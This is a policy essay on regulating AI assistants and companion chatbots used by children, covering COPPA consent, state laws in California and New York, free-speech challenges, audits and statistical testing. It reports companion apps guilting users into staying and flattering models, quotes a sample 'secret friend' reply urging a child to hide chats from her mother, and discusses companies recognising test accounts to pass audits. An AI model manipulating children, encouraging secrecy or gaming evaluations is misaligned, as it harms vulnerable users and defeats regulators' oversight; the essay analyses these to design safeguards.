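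### How much a parent's consent can protect

All of this assumes that parents can make a good decision if companies give them the facts and ask for their permission. The first constraint is their time. Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated in 2008 that an average American would need about 200 hours a year to read the privacy policy of every website they visited. Parents also have their children's apps to read about, and the 2025 amendments make the notices longer.

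Several groups suggested to the FTC that app stores, game consoles or phones should handle consent for every app at once. State attorneys general thought this might let parents hand over sensitive data less often to prove who they are, and kidSAFE said it would cut costs for small developers. Opponents said a single approval would hide what each company does with the data, and Google worried that app stores would become liable for other companies' violations. The FTC left the idea out of the rule.

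Both sides had a point, because consent involves two tasks. One is proving that someone is the child's parent, which a phone or app store could do once for every app. The other is deciding whether a particular assistant may remember the child. That decision is different for each assistant, so its maker should ask the parent directly, preferably when the child first tries to turn memory on.

Even a parent with plenty of time can't know what she is agreeing to when she lets her daughter use an AI assistant. A website's privacy notice can list the information it collects, such as a name, an email address and a favorite color, but an accurate notice for an assistant would have to list anything a child might say over several years, including things about her brother, her friends and her parents' marriage. The parent can consent for her daughter, but not for a friend whose family troubles the daughter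 describes, and COPPA's definition of personal information covers only the child and her own parents.

Parents also have reasons to consent that are unrelated to privacy. In the 2011 survey of parents whose children had joined Facebook too young, most of those who knew about the account had helped create it. A parent who will enter a false birth year so that a child can keep up with her classmates will probably also approve a chatbot's data policy.

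The Alexa case is the best evidence against relying on consent. By Amazon's account, the parents had given verifiable consent, and some had later used the deletion controls. They did everything that COPPA expects of parents, but according to the complaint, Amazon kept the transcripts. Parents could not have discovered this from the app, which showed the recordings as deleted.

Parental consent is still useful for deciding what an assistant remembers about a child. Families reasonably disagree about whether a tutor should remember which fractions a child got wrong, and some autistic children may do much better with an assistant that remembers how they like it to talk. Instead of banning memory for every child, regulators should let parents decide about it, but not about security, deletion deadlines or the use of children's data for training. Agreeing to training does almost nothing for a parent's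 own child, and she can't effectively withdraw her consent once the model has learned from the data.

### Children's privacy from their parents

COPPA protects children from companies, but it lets parents review any personal information a company has collected from a child under 13. For an assistant, that means the full text of every stored conversation. The company must check that the person asking is the parent, but the rule has no exception for cases where the child turned to the assistant because of that parent.

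Parents' access to their children's data was a small problem when the data consisted of a name and a list of hobbies, but it is a bigger one now that more than half of the American children who use AI have asked it about their health or body. This access is mostly good for an eight-year-old. But a 12-year-old who wonders whether she is gay, or whether what her uncle did was normal, may stop asking if she knows her mother can read the answer. If she doesn't know, she may find out only after her mother has read it.

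California handles part of this better. When a child seems to be in imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, a company can alert a linked parent, but only if the alert wouldn't put the child at risk of serious harm, and it must tell the child about the alert. Otherwise it can connect the child directly to a crisis line. The company must also tell children whose accounts are linked to a parent's, in advance and in language suited to their age, that it may notify a parent about signs of danger.

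State legislators probably can't take away the access that COPPA gives parents of children under 13, because the federal law overrides inconsistent state rules. They have more freedom with users aged 13 to 17, for whom a rule could give parents access to the settings, time spent and safety alerts but not the transcripts. A rule could at least require the assistant to tell younger children, before the first conversation and whenever memory is turned on, that a parent can read what they say.

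## Setting rules for how an assistant talks to children

A companion app could show a ten-year-old no advertising, delete her conversations every night, and still tell her that nobody else understands her. The older American rules would not stop it, because they don't cover flattery, feigned friendship or pressure to keep talking. The FCC regulated when educational programs aired and how companies sold things around them, and COPPA governs the data companies collect.

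Television hardly needed such a rule. Fred Rogers told the children watching *Mister Rogers' Neighborhood* that he liked them just the way they were, but he said it to all of them at once, and each episode ended after half an hour.

Companion apps already press users to stay. In 2025, Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School studied 1,200 farewells to six popular companion apps. In about two out of five, the app tried to keep the user from leaving, for example by making them feel guilty or hinting that they would miss something. In experiments with adults, such replies raised engagement after the goodbye by as much as 14 times. There seems to be no comparable experiment with children.

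### The United Kingdom's Children's Code

The nearest precedent for a rule about design is the United Kingdom's Children's Code, which the data protection regulator issued in 2020 and began enforcing in 2021. Under its 15 standards, companies should make the child's best interests a primary consideration and set privacy high by default. The standards also forbid "nudge techniques" that lead children to give up unnecessary data or weaken their privacy settings, such as a large bright "yes" button beside a faint "no".

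The code is based on data protection law, so it covers little of what an assistant says to a child. A 2019 draft would also have banned nudges that extend the time children spend on a service, but the final standard left this out. Companies still may not use children's data in ways shown to harm their wellbeing, and the regulator's guidance applies this to autoplay and similar features. But it would be hard to show that a chatbot violates the code if it flatters every child in the same way, without using their data.

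Companies changed their products around the time enforcement began. In the summer of 2021, YouTube turned off autoplay by default for users under 18, TikTok stopped sending teenagers notifications late in the evening, and Instagram began making younger teenagers' new accounts private by default. Steve Wood, a former deputy commissioner at the regulator, later counted 128 child safety and privacy changes that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap announced between 2017 and 2024, 42 of them in 2021. The timing suggests that the code contributed to these changes, although American legislators were also pressing the same companies that year. Wood's count covers announcements and doesn't measure whether children were better off.

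In 2023 the regulator also issued a preliminary notice against Snap for failing to properly assess the privacy risks that its My AI chatbot posed to teenagers. The regulator closed the case the next year, after Snap revised its assessment. The case did not address what My AI could say to teenagers.

### From a vetoed ban to Adam's Law

California began regulating chatbots' conversations with children in 2025. Its first chatbot law, SB 243, required companies to tell users they knew were minors that they were talking to AI and to remind them every three hours to take a break. Governor Newsom vetoed another bill that year, AB 1064, which applied to companion chatbots "foreseeably capable" of harmful behavior such as encouraging violence or self-harm. In his veto message, reprinted in the California Legislature's staff analysis *AB 1064*, he called such interactions "abhorrent" but objected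 to keeping young people from using the tools at all. The bill's wording gave him some grounds for that objection. A general language model is foreseeably capable of producing almost any sentence, so the safest way to comply would have been to exclude minors.

Common Sense Media, which had sponsored the vetoed bill, then joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure on children and chatbots. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports that child safety advocates and other groups criticized both the measure and the decision to bypass the legislature, and that its two backers halted the effort. Business groups also preferred to go through the legislature, according to CalChamber's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a letter opposing the bill unless amended. That preference makes sense because California's legislature generally can't amend a law that voters have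 passed unless the measure allows it, and a rule about chatbots will need amending.

The bill that followed, SB 1119, or Adam's Law, borrowed the measure's framework. Legislators made its rule on flattery much easier to apply. The June draft barred "excessively sycophantic" replies. It defined these as replies that validated a user mainly to increase engagement, to an extent likely to impair the user's autonomy. Proving that would have required evidence about the company's purpose or the effect on the child. The enacted text, which GovBuddy reproduces, bars praise or flattery that is excessive and "disproportionate to the context", and anyone can form a view on that by reading a transcript.

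Some evidence suggests that flattery does harm. The committee's analysis describes a Stanford study in which AI models endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49 percent more often than human respondents did. After a single conversation with a flattering model, participants were less willing to repair a quarrel and more certain they had been right. They also trusted the flattering model more, so a company that removes the flattery may lose users to one that doesn't.

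### What New York and California prohibit

New York's law goes further. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on October 28, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, six months before California's conversation rules. The bill the legislature passed, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), lists 12 "unsafe AI companion features" that companies may not offer to minors, while California lists 14 kinds of reply that companies must take "reasonable measures" to prevent. Both states prohibit sexual material and the promotion of suicide, self-harm and disordered eating, but they differ more on ordinary conversation.

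| Subject | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Being a person | No suggestion that the assistant is human, alive or has human emotions, even as a fictional character | No claim to be human, conscious, sentient or capable of emotion |
| Friendship | No hint of a personal or professional relationship, or of being an authority figure | No romantic interest, no claim to a special understanding of the child, no encouraging her to rely on it for emotional support |
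| Flattery | None | None that is excessive for the context |
| Opinions | None framed as the assistant's own | No rule |
| The child's feelings | No unprompted questions or comments that go beyond a direct response | No rule |
| Past confidences | No use of health or personal matters after 12 hours or in a later session | Memory off unless a parent turns it on |
| Pressure to stay | No emotional appeals | No discouraging breaks or suggesting that she needs to return often |
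| Secrecy | No encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoiding help | No encouraging her to hide her use or to keep health and safety worries from adults |

New York's rules also cover more products. They apply to any generative AI with a conversational interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", which includes every general chatbot. A research or technical assistant is exempt only if it can't respond on other subjects. As with California's exemption for video games, it is easy to test whether a product qualifies.

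A company must treat every user as a minor until a reasonable age check shows otherwise, and typing an adult birth date doesn't count. Adults who decline the check will therefore also get the children's version. Few of them would mind that the assistant doesn't pretend to be their friend, but many would notice that it can't recall a health problem they mentioned yesterday or tell them which of two cover letters it prefers.

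Several of New York's prohibitions would also affect useful products for children. A math tutor that introduces itself as a tutor may imply a professional relationship. A history app in which Abraham Lincoln answers questions presents a human character. Another prohibition covers replies that "optimize user engagement that supersede" the assistant's safety guardrails, and it is hard to say what test would detect such a reply. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The attorney general can answer some of these questions by issuing regulations, which should probably include sample replies.

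The states also treat an assistant's mistakes differently. In California, a company with good safeguards doesn't break the law when its assistant gives one bad reply. In New York, a feature is unsafe if it produces a forbidden reply "at any point" in a conversation. A company could argue that a single reply isn't a design feature, and a court would have to decide. California's standard is more realistic because no company can guarantee what a language model will output in a billion conversations, though it leaves a lot of room to argue about what is reasonable.

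Some of California's limits don't depend on what the assistant says. Besides following the two-hour daily limit and keeping push notifications off by default, the company must end each session after an hour unless a parent changes the setting. Requiring a parent to make the change is important because teenagers can easily dismiss a limit they control. TikTok introduced a 60-minute daily limit for teenagers in 2023, but they could dismiss it by entering a passcode. Average use fell only from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to internal documents that became public the next year.

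The final California law requires companies to act in fewer emergencies than the June draft would have. The draft would have required them to notify a linked parent within 12 hours whenever a child's account showed a substantial risk of any serious harm the bill covered. The final law requires them to notify a parent or connect the child to a crisis line only when there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm. This will miss some children whose trouble builds slowly, but the draft's broader rule would have produced many more false alarms.

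### Three replies to a lonely ten-year-old

Suppose a ten-year-old tells a general chatbot that nobody sat with her at lunch again and that she has no friends. The assistant could respond in many ways, including these three:

- **The secret friend:** "I'm your friend, and I understand you better than those kids ever could. I get sad when you leave. Let's not tell your mom about our talks."
- **The warm reply:** "I'm so sorry. You're kind and funny, and those kids are missing out. I'm always here if you want to talk."
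- **The practical reply:** "Eating alone is hard, and it happens to lots of kids. Is there a teacher you could tell? We could practice asking someone to sit with you. Do you feel sad at other times too?"

California and New York both prohibit what the secret friend says. California's rules cover its claims to have emotions and a special understanding of the child, and its encouragement to hide her use. New York's cover its suggestions of human emotions, a personal relationship and secrecy. A New York prosecutor could rely on the reply alone, while one in California would also have to show that the company lacked reasonable measures to prevent it.

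New York probably prohibits the warm reply too. The assistant can't know that the girl is funny, so the compliment looks like flattery, and the law sets no minimum amount of flattery. "I'm so sorry" may suggest an emotion, although it is also a common polite phrase. In California, a court could decide either way. The praise may well suit the context, since a grandmother would say the same thing, but "I'm always here if you want to talk" comes close to encouraging the child to rely on the assistant for emotional support.

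The practical reply is lawful in California. In New York, everything before its last sentence is probably lawful. The last sentence asks about the child's feelings, and it is unclear whether that goes beyond "a direct response" to her message. A cautious company would delete the question, although a school counselor would ask it and the answer might reveal that the child is in serious trouble.

A bigger problem is that the assistant can't ask the girl the next day how lunch went, because New York forbids it to use what she said about her well-being in an earlier session. Read literally, this rule also stops a company from using old messages to notice that a child needs help. New York should copy California's exception for information needed for a child's safety.

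### How the first California design code failed

American courts will decide how many of these rules to uphold, and they allow less regulation of online services than of broadcasters. California's attempt to copy the British code shows the effect of that difference.

California's legislature passed the California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act in 2022, and the technology trade group NetChoice sued before it took effect. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis *AB 2246 (Wicks)* (2026), a federal judge blocked the whole act, an appeals court upheld only part of that order, and the judge then blocked much of the act again. In that first appeal, the court left blocked the requirement that companies report on the risk that their services would expose children to harmful material. The state can't easily make companies give opinions about lawful speech and then act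 on those opinions.

In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled again in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026). Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that NetChoice had not justified blocking the definition of a covered service or the rule on estimating ages. This helps drafters who want to cover any service that children are likely to use. But the court agreed that the challenged limits on using data and on manipulative design were probably too vague to enforce. Tech Policy Press' *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* identifies the vague phrases, including "best interests of children" and "material detriment". Both sides claimed to have won. *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, calls the decision a rebuke to the industry, while NetChoice counts five of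 the six provisions it challenged as still blocked.

The first standard of the British code is the best interests of the child. It works there because the regulator publishes long guidance on what it means and usually negotiates before punishing. But an American company that faces a penalty for each affected child can insist on knowing in advance what the law forbids.

The legislature replaced the act with AB 2246, which Newsom signed on the same day as Adam's Law. The enacted text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, drops the phrase "best interests" and requires companies to take reasonable steps to prevent four kinds of harm, including severe and foreseeable emotional harm "to a reasonable child". It doesn't require risk reports, and it includes a clause under which the duty to prevent harm doesn't restrict lawful speech. The law will apply from January 2027 to chatbots that children are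 likely to use, but because of that clause it probably can't be used against a reply merely for being flattering.

Adam's Law uses the same list of four harms but does require a risk assessment. A company that challenges it will probably argue that the state is again making companies report on harmful speech. California's best answer is that a chatbot company is assessing how its own product behaves, whereas a social network would have been judging what other people posted.

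### Whether an assistant's replies are protected speech

If a court treats an assistant's replies as speech, a law that restricts them because of what they express faces strict scrutiny. The state must then show that it has a compelling interest and that no less restrictive rule would work, and few laws meet that standard.

The companies' best precedent is *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to children. The Court rejected the state's argument that games were different because they were interactive, noting that choose-your-own-adventure books had been interactive for decades. It also said that states have no "free-floating power to restrict the ideas to which children may be exposed". A chatbot is more interactive than a game or a book, but that principle applies to it fairly easily.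 Users also have a right to receive information, which doesn't obviously depend on who or what wrote the information. If a 16-year-old asks about a war or about contraception, a law that censors the answer restricts her as well as the company.

The contrary argument is that speech needs a speaker, and nobody at the company chose the assistant's words or even read them. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit, to hold that a Character.AI chatbot's output was speech. The mother of a 14-year-old boy had filed the suit after he had long conversations with the chatbot and died. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the question. However, companies do shape replies in general through training and written instructions, and training an assistant to be neutral about politics is something like an editorial decision.

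Drafters should assume that courts will treat many of an assistant's replies as protected speech, and should choose rules that would survive a challenge on that basis. Default settings look fairly safe. In a case about California's law on addictive social media feeds, the Ninth Circuit (2025) declined to block a rule that made minors' accounts private by default, but found that NetChoice, the trade group challenging the law, would probably defeat a rule on displaying like counts. A ban on assistants claiming to be human also looks defensible, since the state may stop a company from misleading customers about its product. Rules against opinions or mild compliments are the most open to challenge, because they depend on what the words express and cover a lot of harmless talk.

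A drafter who wants rules that a court could apply to a transcript might write:

1. The assistant may not tell a child that it is human, that it has feelings, or that her leaving will hurt it.
2. It may not ask a child to keep a conversation secret or discourage her from seeking help from other people.
3. When a child says that she is leaving, it may not give her a reason to stay.
4. It may not tell a child that her work is correct when it contains errors.
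5. It may play a character in a story or game that the child has asked for, but it must drop the role if she sincerely asks what it is or seems to be in danger.

These rules would forbid the secret friend and allow both of the other replies, including the question about feeling sad. They also would not restrict Lincoln. But a companion could obey all five and still become a lonely child's main company every evening, so the rules must be combined with limits on time, memory and notifications.

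### Congress and the states

Several federal bills would govern how chatbots talk to minors. The GUARD Act would ban minors from using companion chatbots, which would raise the objection that Newsom made to AB 1064. The SAFE BOTS Act, a much milder House bill from December 2025, would require chatbots to tell minors that they are talking to an AI, provide crisis hotline information and suggest a break after three hours. It would also override state laws on the same matters, which could leave children in New York and California with less protection than they have now.

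Levy reported in late October that Congress was doing little to regulate AI and that President Trump had warned states against regulating it themselves. An executive order from December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order said the administration's proposal for a national law should not override state child safety protections, but that exception doesn't apply to the lawsuits. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. Congress could, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a long moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

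Companies reasonably complain that state rules conflict. From July 2027, the same assistant may tell a child in Los Angeles which ending to her story it prefers, but it probably may not tell a child in Buffalo. Congress could settle this by setting a national minimum and letting states go further. It would do better to wait a year or two before setting a maximum, so that researchers could compare how long children in each state talk to the same assistant, and whether lonely children turn to other people or to another app.

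## Checking whether companies comply

A company can assure New York that its assistant never flatters a child, and the state has no simple way to check. Children talk to assistants in private, and only the company has a complete record. Regulators missed a lot even with television, where anyone could watch what a station aired.

### Asking stations to report themselves

When a station renews its license, it must either certify that it complied with the advertising limits or explain how and why it broke them. In its 2011 review, GAO found that almost all of the FCC's enforcement of the children's rules began with these explanations. Of the roughly 7,000 violations, which came from more than 600 stations, 5,332 were for exceeding the time limits and 847 were for breaking other advertising rules, such as the ban on host-selling.

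Stations had good reason to report their own violations, because a station that hid one risked a larger fine or even its license. But they could report only the violations they noticed. One independent station told GAO that it didn't monitor its children's programs and wouldn't know if they broke the rules. Reports could also come years late. In December 2006 a network sent its affiliates an advertisement that violated the rules, and most of those stations would not have to report it until license renewals resumed in 2012. The FCC had no system for checking that each of them eventually did.

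From 2000 to 2004 the FCC also watched some children's programs itself, sampling two to four hours a year on each of about 25 stations. It found one violation in five years and stopped, concluding that its staff's time was better spent on other work. But the samples totaled at most 500 hours. If stations broke a rule once every thousand hours, a sample of that size would contain no violations about 60 percent of the time.

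Cable operators and satellite companies don't go through the same license renewal, so nobody asked them to certify anything, and none had ever voluntarily reported a violation. When FCC staff added cable to their monitoring in 2003, they found two violations on networks that reached more than 85 million households. One network had repeated an unlawful advertisement 31 times over about a year, and the other had exceeded the time limits 591 times. The FCC found no violations the next year and ended the monitoring. In 2006 an advertising industry body noticed that a commercial during a children's program showed a DVD featuring the program's characters. A senior FCC official told GAO he hadn't known about it.

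GAO recommended regular oversight of cable and satellite. By 2015 the FCC had carried out one more review, found no violations and decided against annual audits, according to GAO.

Like the cable operators, AI companies have no license to renew, so they have no regular occasion to report their own violations. A rule could create one by requiring a named executive to certify compliance every year, with a penalty for false statements. This would expose violations the company already knows about, such as a time limit that failed to switch on. It would be much less effective at exposing violations in the assistant's replies, because nobody at the company has read most of them.

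### Relying on parents

The FCC relied on the public to catch weak educational programs, but station staff told GAO that people rarely asked to see the files stations kept for the public. GAO also held ten focus groups with 90 parents in five cities. When shown the E/I label, 44 of them recognized it and two knew what it meant. Focus groups don't represent the whole country, but the national survey in 2000 had also found that most parents didn't know about the labels.

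Once GAO explained the arrangement, parents in all ten groups said that the television industry should have little or no part in deciding which programs count as educational, because it had a conflict of interest. GAO recommended that the FCC inform parents better, and the FCC generally agreed. GAO later closed the recommendation because the FCC had not acted on it.

Complaints about program content were rare, and organized groups made the serious ones. One group's 2004 petition against a Washington-area station was still pending when GAO published its review seven years later.

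Parents will find it harder to complain about an AI assistant because they can't object to a conversation they haven't seen, and a lonely child is unlikely to report an assistant for being too affectionate. California's SB 1119 requires companies to accept incident reports from outsiders and requires the attorney general to open a complaint channel by 2028. The June draft would also have let people read the reports others had sent to the company, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The legislature was wrong to drop that provision, because a parent who finds one disturbing reply may take it for a fluke, but probably wouldn't after reading 40 similar reports.

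### Safe harbor programs

COPPA allows the FTC to leave part of the checking to industry. An organization can submit guidelines for websites and apps, and if the FTC approves them, it treats members that follow them as complying with the law. When the FTC approved a program run by the company Aristotle in 2012, it listed its criteria. The guidelines must protect children at least as well as the COPPA rule does, and the program must independently assess its members and give them effective incentives to comply.

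Members pay for the program, so it loses a customer if it expels a careless company, and that company may be able to join another program.

In 2021 FTC staff warned Aristotle that they were concerned about how it monitored its members and might withdraw approval of its COPPA safe harbor program. The lawyers Millar and Marshall (2021) report that Aristotle told the agency on June 1 that it was leaving, and that the FTC announced its removal on August 4. It was the first of the seven approved programs to lose its status. According to the FTC, its official Samuel Levine said there was "a clear conflict of interest" when companies fund the bodies that police them. MediaPost's *Aristotle Removed From COPPA 'Safe Harbor' Program* reports that Aristotle denied deliberately departing from the standards and said FTC staff had never suggested it had.

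Since Aristotle had already resigned, the case shows only that the FTC can embarrass a program into leaving. Parents also did not learn from the removal which of the apps Aristotle had approved were breaking the rules.

The FTC's 2025 amendments to COPPA made the programs more open. Each must now publish a list of its members and the sites and apps it has certified, and update it every six months. It must also give the FTC a yearly report that includes complaints about members and any discipline it imposed. Every three years, it must describe the technology it uses to assess members. The public list may be the most useful of these requirements, because a journalist or researcher can choose a certified app from it and test whether the app deserves its certificate. But the FTC still receives the results of the programs' own assessments in summary form, and members still pay the fees.

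A safe harbor program for AI assistants would appeal to companies and to regulators with small budgets. It would be more trustworthy if the regulator collected the fees and assigned the assessors, so that a company couldn't choose a lenient one.

### Measuring what apps send

Researchers don't need a company's permission to install its app and see what it does. *Won't Somebody Think of the Children?* (Reyes, Wijesekera and colleagues, 2018) examined 5,855 of the most popular free children's apps for Android phones. The researchers used phones with modified software that logged the personal data each app read, and they recorded what it sent over the internet. A program tapped the screen at random in place of a child. The program couldn't give verifiable parental consent, so any data the apps sent that required a parent's permission was sent without it.

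The researchers found that 73 percent of the apps sent out sensitive data and that 184 apps shared the phone's location. They concluded that a majority were potentially violating COPPA, mainly because of code that developers had taken from other companies for purposes such as advertising. Many of those companies offered a setting that switched off tracking in children's apps, but most developers either didn't use it or used it wrongly. Much of the problem may therefore have been carelessness, which a safe harbor program could have fixed with a phone call. The apps that such programs had certified didn't appear clearly better than the rest.

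The researchers were right to say "potentially", because COPPA allows companies to use some identifiers without consent for their internal operations, and they couldn't see what a company did with data after receiving it. Even so, they checked thousands of apps, while the FTC typically sues one company at a time. The FTC's case against Apitor, the toy robot maker, was about the same problem.

This method would catch a talking bear that sends recordings to an advertising company. It would miss most of what matters about the bear's maker, because an assistant has to send a child's words to its maker's computers to reply. The traffic looks the same whether the company deletes the words that evening or keeps them for ten years. The method also would not have detected the Alexa transcripts that Amazon had not deleted.

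### Letting an auditor inside

Some recent settlements require companies to check their own compliance more closely or let someone else check it. Disney's 2025 settlement over mislabeled YouTube videos requires it to run a ten-year program that reviews whether each video it uploads is directed at children, and to check every year how well the program works. *It's all about the kids*, a commentary by the law firm Reed Smith, notes that the FTC's chairman admitted this was a burden. Disney may phase out the program if YouTube adopts age checks that can ensure compliance with COPPA and Disney uses them.

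Disney reviews its videos itself, but the videos and their effects are public, so a parent can notice when a cartoon carries the wrong label. A similar program for a companion app could require the company to review each character before children can use it. To check those reviews, outsiders would need a list of the approved characters and a way to talk to them.

In August 2026, Meta and the states proposed a settlement, subject to Judge Gonzalez Rogers's approval, in which Meta agreed to an outside auditor. *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety* (Ruwitch, 2026) reports that the auditor would have "expansive access to information and resources" and the right to talk to the attorneys general. Such access matters because an outsider with only an Instagram account could not learn what Meta's internal studies found. At the trial, Arturo Béjar, a whistleblower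 and former Meta employee, testified that those studies found young users had harmful experiences much more often than the company acknowledged publicly.

California's SB 1119 extends audits to companies that nobody has sued. The June draft required an audit every year, under rules that the attorney general would write. Under the enacted text, which GovBuddy reproduces, a company must have its first audit by January 1, 2029, or before it first releases the chatbot if that is later. After that, it needs an audit every two years, and another before any major update that its own risk assessment shows would increase the risk to children. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. The exemption spares start-ups a real expense, but it also covers many small companion apps and toy makers.

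The auditor examines whether the company has and follows policies for obeying the law, and must describe how the company tested its safeguards. The law doesn't require the auditor to talk to the chatbot.

Nobody certifies the auditors either. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the text and history of a companion law, describes a state registry that must open by January 1, 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may do this work. They must pay a fee, provide information about themselves and avoid conflicts of interest, and the state can investigate complaints and remove them from the registry. Registration is closer to a listing than to a professional license. Since the first audits are due the day the registry must open, unregistered auditors may well carry out most of them.

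The legislature also weakened the independence rules. An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking one only during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to work for the company next year has a reason to be lenient.

According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), another new law, SB 813, sets criteria for designating independent organizations to verify AI systems. These organizations may eventually do some of the missing vetting. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both audit laws because national and international standards are still developing. It has a point about cost, since a company may have to pay for several slightly different audits. SB 1119 reduces that problem by accepting an audit done for another law if its scope is substantially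 similar.

Most of what the auditors find will stay secret:

| Who | What they can see under SB 1119 |
|---|---|
| The auditor | All the documents reasonably necessary, though the company may restrict copying and note-taking |
| The attorney general | A summary of every audit, and the full report on request "for cause", with trade secrets removed |
| The public | A high-level summary on the company's website |
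| Researchers | The same as the public |

The June draft would have given qualified researchers access to anonymized and combined audit data. Without that access, they can't compare one company's safeguards with another's. The law requires a company officer to confirm that the summary sent to the attorney general is accurate, but not under penalty of perjury. A drafter should require companies to publish their failure rates for each kind of harm, though there are good reasons to keep some other details private, such as the exact phrases that trigger a suicide alert.

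### Why an assistant is harder to inspect

An AI assistant can answer the same question differently each time because it writes one word or part of a word at a time, usually picking partly at random from those likely to come next. An inspector who gets a harmless answer on Monday may therefore get a bad one on Tuesday. Each answer also affects the rest of the conversation.

An assistant's replies also depend on the earlier conversation, so a ten-year-old who has been talking to it for an hour may get a different response to "i have to go eat dinner" from one who has just started. SB 1119's rules on memory for older teenagers reflect this. They refer to the risk that safety measures will degrade and suggest limits on long conversations.

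An update can make an audit out of date, just as it can a trial of an AI tutor. SB 1119 requires a new audit after an update only if the company judges that it has increased the risk, which gives the company an incentive to conclude that it hasn't.

### Testing with invented children

Outsiders can still test an assistant by talking to it. The researchers who told five chatbots a child's age and Fowler's testers, who posed as teenagers, both found failures that way. A regulator could turn their approach into a routine:

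1. Before testing, write down what counts as a failure, in words that two people reading the same transcript would apply in the same way. "Gives a child a reason to stay after she says goodbye" works. "Is manipulative" doesn't.
2. Write several hundred situations for invented children of different ages, with help from teachers and child psychologists. Some of the children state their age, some only hint at it, and some have entered a false birth date. Include plain homework questions and requests for help, so that an assistant can't pass by refusing to talk.
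3. Use the app or toy that children use, on accounts opened like any customer's, without telling the company.
4. Have a second language model play the child, because a fixed script stops making sense when the assistant replies unexpectedly. People should read enough of the results to confirm that the child still sounds ten.
5. Run each situation about ten times. Keep some conversations to five messages, let others run to 100, and continue some over a week with memory switched on.
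6. Let software flag suspicious transcripts. People then read all of those and a random sample of the others, to estimate how many failures the software missed.
7. Repeat a smaller version every month and after each announced update, with some situations that the tester has never published.

Steps 3 and 7 require secrecy because companies can learn to pass a test. In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognize an emissions test and pollute less during it. An AI company could similarly recognize testers' accounts or train its model on the published situations. The training could happen by accident, since published tests easily end up in the text that models learn from.

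Companies may also close the accounts of researchers who pose as children, and terms of service often forbid automated use. A law should protect researchers who test in good faith, as long as they involve no real children and promptly report serious failures to the company.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the testers run 3,000 conversations and find no failures. If the assistant actually failed in 0.1 percent of conversations, the chance of a clean result would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 percent. By the usual standard of 95 percent confidence, the test rules out failure rates above 0.1 percent. It can't rule out a rate of about 0.1 percent, which would mean 10,000 failures in 10 million conversations.

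A handy approximation is to divide 3 by the number of clean conversations.

| Conversations with no failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures in 10 million conversations at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |

Software can hold 30,000 conversations fairly cheaply, but a person reading them at five minutes each would need 2,500 hours, which is more than a year's work. The procedure therefore needs software to do the first reading.

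The arithmetic assumes that the test conversations are independent of each other and resemble real ones, and neither is quite true. Running 30 situations 100 times each also makes 3,000 conversations, but even if none of them produces a failure, almost a tenth of the situations children get into could still be dangerous. Running 300 situations ten times each lowers that figure to about 1 percent.

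The test situations will also be harder than most real conversations, so the rates don't apply to all 10 million. If one real conversation in 100 involves a child in distress, the result of a test made up entirely of such conversations is consistent with up to 100 failures, not 10,000. A regulator should publish the rate for each type of situation instead of one overall figure.

A rule that demanded "no failures in testing" would reward companies for testing less. An assistant that fails in 0.5 percent of conversations has about a 22 percent chance of completing 300 test conversations without a failure, and almost no chance of completing 3,000. The rule should therefore set both the number of conversations and the highest acceptable failure rate, and the rate should depend on the harm. Excessive praise in one reply in 100 may be tolerable. For replies that encourage self-harm, a limit of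 one in 10,000 would be a reasonable start, and showing that an assistant meets it takes about 30,000 conversations without a failure.

When retesting an assistant after an update, testers need about 2,300 conversations with each version to reliably detect that a failure rate has doubled from 1 to 2 percent, and about 23,500 to detect a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 percent. Monthly tests of a few thousand conversations will therefore catch an update that makes an assistant much clingier, but they will usually miss a small increase in a rare but severe failure.

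To check for rare failures, the auditor has to look at real conversations, which only the company has. That conflicts with the privacy rules, because a child who told an assistant about her parents' argument didn't expect an auditor to read it. But the auditor could run the flagging software on the company's own computers and take away only the totals. For example, the software could count how often an assistant answered a goodbye with a plea to stay, and the auditor could report how that number changed between updates without reading what any child had said.

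## Setting penalties and deciding who enforces

If an auditor finds that an assistant pleads with children to stay when they say goodbye, the company might fix this because it fears a fine, because an order tells it exactly what to change, or because it needs something from the regulator. The record on children's television and websites gives more support to the second and third reasons than to the first. Univision paid $24 million for counting telenovelas as educational programs when it needed the FCC's consent to its sale. YouTube, Instagram and TikTok changed their settings for teenagers in 2021, before the British regulator had fined anyone under the Children's Code. These are only a few cases, and the companies also faced other pressures in each.

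### The license that stations almost never lost

The FCC can refuse to renew a station's license, which takes the station off the air. A big-city station can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so in principle this is the harshest penalty in the regulation of children's media. The FCC seems never to have used it over the children's rules, and stations have rarely lost licenses for any other reason. The FCC wanted to renew the license of WLBT in Jackson, Mississippi, which had kept supporters of civil rights off the air, but a federal appeals court took the license away in 1969. RKO General lost its Boston television station in 1982, after more than a decade of hearings and appeals, because it had not been candid with the FCC about its parent company's misconduct.

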